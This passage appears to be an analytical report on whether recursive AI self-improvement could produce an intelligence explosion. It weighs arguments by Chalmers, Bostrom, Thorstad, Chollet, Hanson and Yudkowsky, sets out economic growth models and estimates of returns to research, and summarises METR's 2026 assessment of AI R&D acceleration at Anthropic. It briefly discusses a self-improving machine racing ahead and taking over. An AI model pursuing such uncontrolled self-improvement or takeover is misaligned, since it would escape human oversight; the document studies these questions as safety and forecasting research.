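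If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, 49 rounds are enough for a hundredfold gain. If the gain instead halves each round, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many systems follow. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the gain changes from one round to the next, and Chalmers says the thesis is perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument. The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers.

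The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only over the rounds needed to reach AI++. Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

He also offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about, such as skill in science, that rises with the first. If programs that are good at programming can write programs that are better at it, programming ability explodes and scientific skill follows. This version makes another assumption explicit, that the two abilities rise together. They might not, since a machine could become vastly better at programming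 but little better at, for example, settling a war.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis itself. He expects that a 10 per cent gain in ability will produce breakthroughs that make the next gain larger, and his example is Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one example from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that gains will keep their size through many rounds. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. And Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't show a designer producing a better designer.

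These criticisms defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers can also fall back on the weaker claim that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with speed more directly. Thorstad sets out its central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

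Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit.

Bostrom assumes that a system's contribution to optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. In his more dramatic model, recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to add another unit. If people have been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system now begins to contribute as much as they do, the next three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite after 18 months.

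Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A machine that could read might absorb the whole Library of Congress, its owners could buy more hardware, and a single missing insight might complete the design. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but insufficient, because neither implies rapid improvement over many powers of ten. Humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. The single insight is possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that one exists.

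The claim that recalcitrance falls rests on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom supposes that the capacity of computer systems doubled every 18 months while optimisation power stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that the effort behind each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that intelligence rises in step with hardware, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

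Whether recalcitrance has risen depends on what counts as one unit of intelligence. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, even with the extra researchers included. If each doubling counts as one unit instead, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. Whichever unit is used, how fast an AI would improve itself depends on how much more research it can do each time its hardware doubles, which transistor counts don't measure.

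### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is improbable enough to need strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. His first objection is that it is extraordinary to claim that growth will keep accelerating over several powers of ten. Past acceleration is a poor guide to future growth, because growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

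This objection is weaker against Chalmers than against Bostrom. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years at a constant growth rate. Chalmers's argument requires AI++ only within decades of AI+, so steady exponential growth could be enough, though it would have to continue for a long time.

The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to the approval of more than forty new drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Putting machines in charge wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

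One reply is that growth can accelerate even while returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only three quarters as long. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much work, growth would slow. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case with economic models in which AI can replace most human labour and a richer economy can pay for more AI workers.

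Thorstad answers that he never treated diminishing returns as decisive. He notes that several models of an intelligence explosion already include them, but defending those models requires evidence that research effort will grow fast enough to compensate. He also distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker claims about the economy, which he thinks deserve serious consideration. The economy could start growing ten times as fast as it does today, and stay at that rate, without any machine becoming a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

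This is a fair answer, but it makes the second objection much weaker than the fishing comparison suggests. The drug figures show that a fixed amount of human effort produces fewer new drugs over time. New drugs don't help researchers find more drugs, so the figures can't show what happens when each discovery increases the effort available for the next.

Bottlenecks are the third objection. If nine tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Making the nine tenths ten times faster makes the whole only 5.3 times faster. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and it is implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

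Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to look for ways around such delays. A system that can reinvest its gains should prefer quick returns to large ones. An improvement of 0.1 per cent every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, which beats an investment that returns a hundredfold after one year. A self-improving AI would therefore rewrite its code before it built a chip factory. But this helps only until improvements to the code run out, after which the AI has to wait for the factory.

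The fourth objection concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must therefore stop somewhere, as Chalmers agrees. But whether a limit leaves room for an explosion depends on how far away it is. Yudkowsky calculates that the brain uses about a million times the theoretical minimum energy for each operation, so human thinking is far from the physical limits of computation.

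Thorstad's last objection is that performance improves much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

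For chess and Go, the result is linear in Elo ratings but not in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better, because an extra day of forecast range has a plain meaning on any scale. However, none of these programs helped to design its successor, so the survey measures the gains from more computing power without any added effect of feedback.

Together, the objections are stronger against growth that continues over many powers of ten than against a short burst of growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent philosophical criticism, reaches a similar conclusion. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

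### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that a machine can have general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet disputed this in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always develops in a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably be of little use, and children who grow up without human contact don't acquire ordinary human abilities. Much of what people call a scientist's intelligence is in books, instruments and colleagues. If so, a better brain is soon limited by its surroundings.

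Chollet added that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces tools that make scientists more productive, yet he sees roughly steady progress even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky argued that the brain makes an enormous difference even when the environment is the same, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to do science. He also argued that a mind can work far outside the conditions that shaped it, because human brains evolved on the savannah but can plan a flight to the Moon. He had already answered the point about science in 2013. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons process information, so the history of science shows only what happens without this feedback.

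The examples of the feral child and the home-raised chimpanzee are compatible, because human ability needs both a human brain and a human upbringing. An AI that learns from human writing starts with much of the culture that Chollet considers essential. But he may still be right about how fast progress can be, because a more intelligent chemist has to wait for the same reactions, and a machine that has read every paper still needs new experiments to learn more than they contain.

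### Past growth or underlying causes?

A disagreement about method underlies this exchange. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over it in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their slang for an AI that suddenly races ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view. People who predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping are more accurate if they recall last year's date than if they picture each errand. For AI, Hanson looks at earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. The pattern suggests to him that another jump is due within about a century, and that it would shorten the economy's doubling time from roughly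 15 years to between a week and a month.

Hanson therefore also expects very fast growth, but he doubts that one small team or machine could improve itself in isolation and then take over the world. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. It had a remarkable lead and a plan for using its tools to improve its tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

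Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart's tools helped the team with its work but didn't change the researchers' brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. This difference is real, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights unless one AI could generate thousands of them on its own.

Yudkowsky borrows an argument from economics to explain why past curves may mislead. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a government couldn't rely on this pattern, because workers and employers would change their behaviour once they expected inflation to continue. Similarly, the curves of technological progress come from the work of researchers with human brains, so they may not hold once faster or better minds do the research.

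Hanson objects that anyone can invent causes such as "optimisation power". He wants such concepts shown to work on familiar cases before anyone applies them to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky answers that the outside view is no more secure, because people choose different comparisons. Ray Kurzweil compares AI with Moore's law, Hanson compares it with farming and industry, and another participant in these discussions compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed.

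Yudkowsky is probably right that the old curves won't hold once the researchers change. But he admits that his model implies only that progress will be faster, which could mean anything from a modest speed-up to an explosion. Hanson's estimate is more precise than four transitions can justify. The recent experiments with self-modifying agents are closer to what Hanson asked for, because they test the supposed cause on a small scale. They also bear on Yudkowsky's 2013 prediction that a self-improving system would either get stuck or break through into rapid growth, with little room for steady progress in between. So far, the agents have improved for dozens of rounds and then slowed. This fits the first possibility, but they may have slowed because their language models were fixed.

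### The empirical assumptions

Some parts of the argument, such as the choice of a scale for intelligence, are matters of definition, but the assumptions in the table are empirical. No case includes a designer more intelligent than people, so all the evidence about the amplification premise is indirect.

| Assumption | Case that bears on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve | Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution | Moderate support |
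| Engineers can keep extending the method that produces AI | Evolved image networks and coding agents | Real gains, but within limits that people set |
| More intelligent people or machines are better designers | The twentieth-century rise in test scores | A 30-point rise brought no obvious renaissance, though the tests may have missed the abilities that matter |
| A better designer makes a proportionately better successor | Hyperagents | A head start after 50 rounds that had almost disappeared after 200 |
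| Improvement doesn't become too hard too quickly | Hominin brains and Moore's law | Brains didn't need exponentially more tissue, but each doubling of transistors took more research |
| Slow parts of the process don't hold back the rest | AlphaEvolve | A 23 per cent speed-up of one operation cut training time by 1 per cent |
| Rounds are short | Human generations and coding agents | Decades for people, about eight hours for a scaffold and months for a new model |

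## Growth models of self-improvement: returns and the length of the loop

Several of these assumptions fit into one equation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and which many recent models of self-improving AI use as a starting point:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of work a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If a new version of the software does the same work on half the computers, A has doubled.

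The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. But people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 per cent faster.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A:

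growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles. Bostrom's recalcitrance and Thorstad's comparison of research with fishing in a pond express a similar idea. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research drives growth within the model, but lasting growth depends on a supply of researchers from outside it.

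In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that ideas had become harder to find in fields including farming, drug development and computer chips. They estimated the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's law. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort.

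This ratio is called the returns to research effort, or r. In Jones's equation, r = λ/β. For chips, r was about 5, which shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. That figure counts spending on equipment as well as researchers, and it would be lower for researchers alone. Progress in chips didn't accelerate despite the high r, because the chips weren't doing the research.

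### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much computing power is available, C, and how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

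The same condition can be written as p > 1, where p = 1+λ−β is the whole exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter r for this exponent in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whereas in most estimates r is λ/β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, for example, Ord's r is 1.3 and the r in most estimates is 1.5.

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about five years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 15 years. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict the speed of an intelligence explosion.

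Ord also notes that a rise in A in this model means more AI labour, not more intelligent AI. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more capable whenever that helped more than adding labour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in AI efficiency from improvements in AI capability. In its model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need people. If people are still needed for important steps, greater efficiency alone soon brings little benefit. An economy of identical AI researchers is therefore possible only once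 capability has risen far enough. The simpler equation assumes that it has, because it lets AI do every task.

### Growth in discrete rounds

These equations also assume that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, gains arrive in steps, because a company may spend months training a model before using it for research. Suppose p is 2, so the growth rate doubles whenever A doubles, and A starts at 1 with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year. If gains feed back continuously, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If they feed back only once a year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. Growth is still super-exponential, but A remains finite after any number of years.

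The requirement that rounds shrink towards zero comes from a theorem that Ord proved. If the rounds take times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't make A infinite. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish within that total, and A passes every level unless the gains shrink fast enough that their total is finite.

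Growth can be singular only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, so even enormous gains can't produce singular growth. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years. Adding just 1/n to A in each round is enough for A to reach infinity in that time, although progress would be slow for most of the century. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will be over the next ten years.

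Generation time is different from doubling time. In the yearly sequence above, each round takes a year, but A doubles many times within a single later round, so its doubling time falls towards zero. A shrinking doubling time is a sign of super-exponential growth but doesn't establish that growth is singular.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of singular growth in 1985, with the same timing as Chalmers's later sequence. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last:

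2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs at least that long to make the new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, so they finish at year 3.75, when computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling takes three months, so growth becomes exponential, with speed rising 16-fold a year. At year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the three-month limit they would be infinitely fast.

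The eventual growth rate depends heavily on the length of the shortest possible round. If it were six months, speed would eventually rise 4-fold a year, and if it were one month, about 4,000-fold. Real chip development would be slower than any of these, because sustaining Moore's law has required growing amounts of labour and money as well as faster thinking.

Rounds of AI development probably have a minimum length too, so Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Growth would start at roughly the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI shortened the rounds, the growth rate would rise, making growth super-exponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, then slow near some upper limit. The chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could set that limit long before AI reached any ultimate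 limit of intelligence.

The fast exponential phase in this forecast depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. Ord considers that plausible, but he doesn't derive it from data. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research. It has more than 20 authors, from universities, AI companies and other organisations. The paper takes its values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article by Ho and Whitfill published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

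Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent uncertainty ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with growth that slows down even if AI does all the work.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

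The λ of 1.40 is higher than Jones's equation was meant to allow. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones included λ because researchers get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to additional researchers came from better-equipped laboratories. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

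The result also depends on continuous feedback. By the third doubling, A doubles in less than three months, yet training a leading model can take three months or more. If the AI workforce improved only once every three months, with the other numbers unchanged, software would take about 27 months to reach the efficiency it reaches in 17 months in the continuous model. That is still very fast, but the wait between improvements adds about ten months. Companies might reduce this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten each run, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

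The data behind r have several other weaknesses:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area. If researchers in neighbouring areas also contributed and their numbers grew faster, true research effort grew faster than the count, and r is lower than estimated.
- They measured progress by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a model, which may respond differently to research.
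- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds. Including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize". Even a precise estimate of r would cover only the range of progress already observed. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Ord adds that singular growth depends on the whole future path, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An r above 1 today is some evidence that progress will accelerate in the near future, but weak evidence about how long the acceleration would last.

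The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over from people. Chan and colleagues estimate that this jump could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. These AI researchers would also all have to share one company's computers for their experiments.

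### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

Most AI research consists of testing ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If AI researchers multiplied while the computers stayed the same, each would have far less computing power.

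How much this would slow them down depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thinking can replace experiments, for example because careful planning avoids a hundred useless trials. They are complements if neither is worth much without the other. Economists often describe the range of possibilities with a formula such as

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

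where E is the computing power for experiments, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. If ρ (rho) is above zero, unlimited labour can raise research effort without limit. If ρ is below zero, computing power sets a ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post that works through this case, gives a similar ceiling of about 30. With ρ at −0.5, the ceiling in the formula above would be only 4.

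A thirtyfold speed-up would initially fit ten years of software progress into four months, so there could be a dramatic burst of progress even with a ceiling on how much more labour can speed up research. Once research reaches that ceiling, the feedback stops, and growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred this from how spending changed with relative prices. If computing power becomes cheaper compared with salaries and companies shift most of their spending towards it, the two are probably substitutes. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in the basic model, but as complements in a second model that accounts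 for the size of the leading AI models.

In the second model, experiments are useful only if their size grows in proportion to that of the largest models. Suppose a company has enough computers to run 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. If that training run becomes ten times as big and the experiments grow with it, the same computers can run only ten. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem in this model, because it makes the largest training runs more powerful to the same degree as it reduces the computing power a given experiment needs.

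Small experiments sometimes predict what will work in large models. Performance improves with size in regular patterns, which let researchers extrapolate from very small models, and AI might discover better ways of doing this. But some ideas help only at a large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce. Chan and colleagues regard the question as unsettled. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to settle it, especially since the answer changes with the model.

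Computing power could also limit progress after an experiment has succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for training language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the limit with an extreme case, in which T is the computing power used for training and capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until T also rises.

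The past pattern may partly reflect what companies were looking for. A company that expects its computing power to grow tenfold has good reason to search for algorithms that work best on large systems. With a fixed amount of computing power, AI researchers might search for different algorithms and find them. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, and university groups with small budgets already do some such research.

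Holding computing power fixed also removes one of the main sources of recent progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its recent pace. But companies would probably keep buying chips, and better AI would bring in revenue to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in one version of their model, but expect it to be slower than feedback through software alone.

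### How much one point of capability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI is already good enough at research for its progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

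Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is a version of r that counts computing power as well as people. The paper sets it at 1 because training efficiency and research resources have each roughly tripled every year. For the last quantity, the paper uses 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

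With a return of 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Those 4.5 ECI points must therefore make research at least twice as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point (1 ÷ 6.5). If Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did, acceleration would be self-sustaining at that moment.

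Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey believed AI made them about four times as productive. To meet the 15 per cent condition, those 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

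The fourfold figure is employees' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4 per cent per point. Speeding up an engineer's tasks speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research needs experiments as well as engineers.

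But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point may have been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the average gain over those points would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but could become so soon.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming research effort triples every year and the 6.5 stays the same.

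| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Main training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Main training, figure used above | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

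With the highest estimate of progress, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. A gain of 4 per cent would fall short in every row. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AI is still below the threshold, but this conclusion depends heavily on two uncertain numbers.

Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and the parts it improves least would limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could accelerate in areas with quick, reliable tests, such as coding and mathematics, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to judge.

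In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People continued to find improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the agents' results come from a single run, but it is direct evidence that extra AI labour can lose its value faster than extra human labour does.

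More precise estimates would require figures that AI companies don't publish, especially how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers. These shares may be changing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

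## Anthropic in 2026: AI speeding up the work of building AI

Cunningham and colleagues had to judge AI's effect on AI research mostly from outside the companies that do it. METR's staff, however, worked with internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). R&D here means the research and engineering that go into new models.

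METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also provided data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the history of efficiency gains, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

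### The central estimate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the whole pattern of scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

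Analysts detect an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment on METR's chart, gives the new slope as 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15.

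A straight line on this index already represents exponential growth in what models can do. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. If that relationship also held for AECI, task length would have doubled every four months at the old rate and would now double every two months.

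### How the estimate changes with the method

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only how far the scores scatter around the lines, not uncertainty about which models to include, where to place the break, or whether the index measures the right thing. METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data and got results from 1.1 to 2.9.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
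| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz adds that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model about six weeks before METR's report, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Later models have therefore made the line steeper, as we would expect if progress were still accelerating, but three models are too few to establish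 that it is.

A single jump could also make the line steeper. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1 point above it. If progress had continued at the old 15 points a year and Mythos had added a one-off 6, the year's total would have been 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos belonged to a new class of larger models, in which case growth might slow again after the jump.

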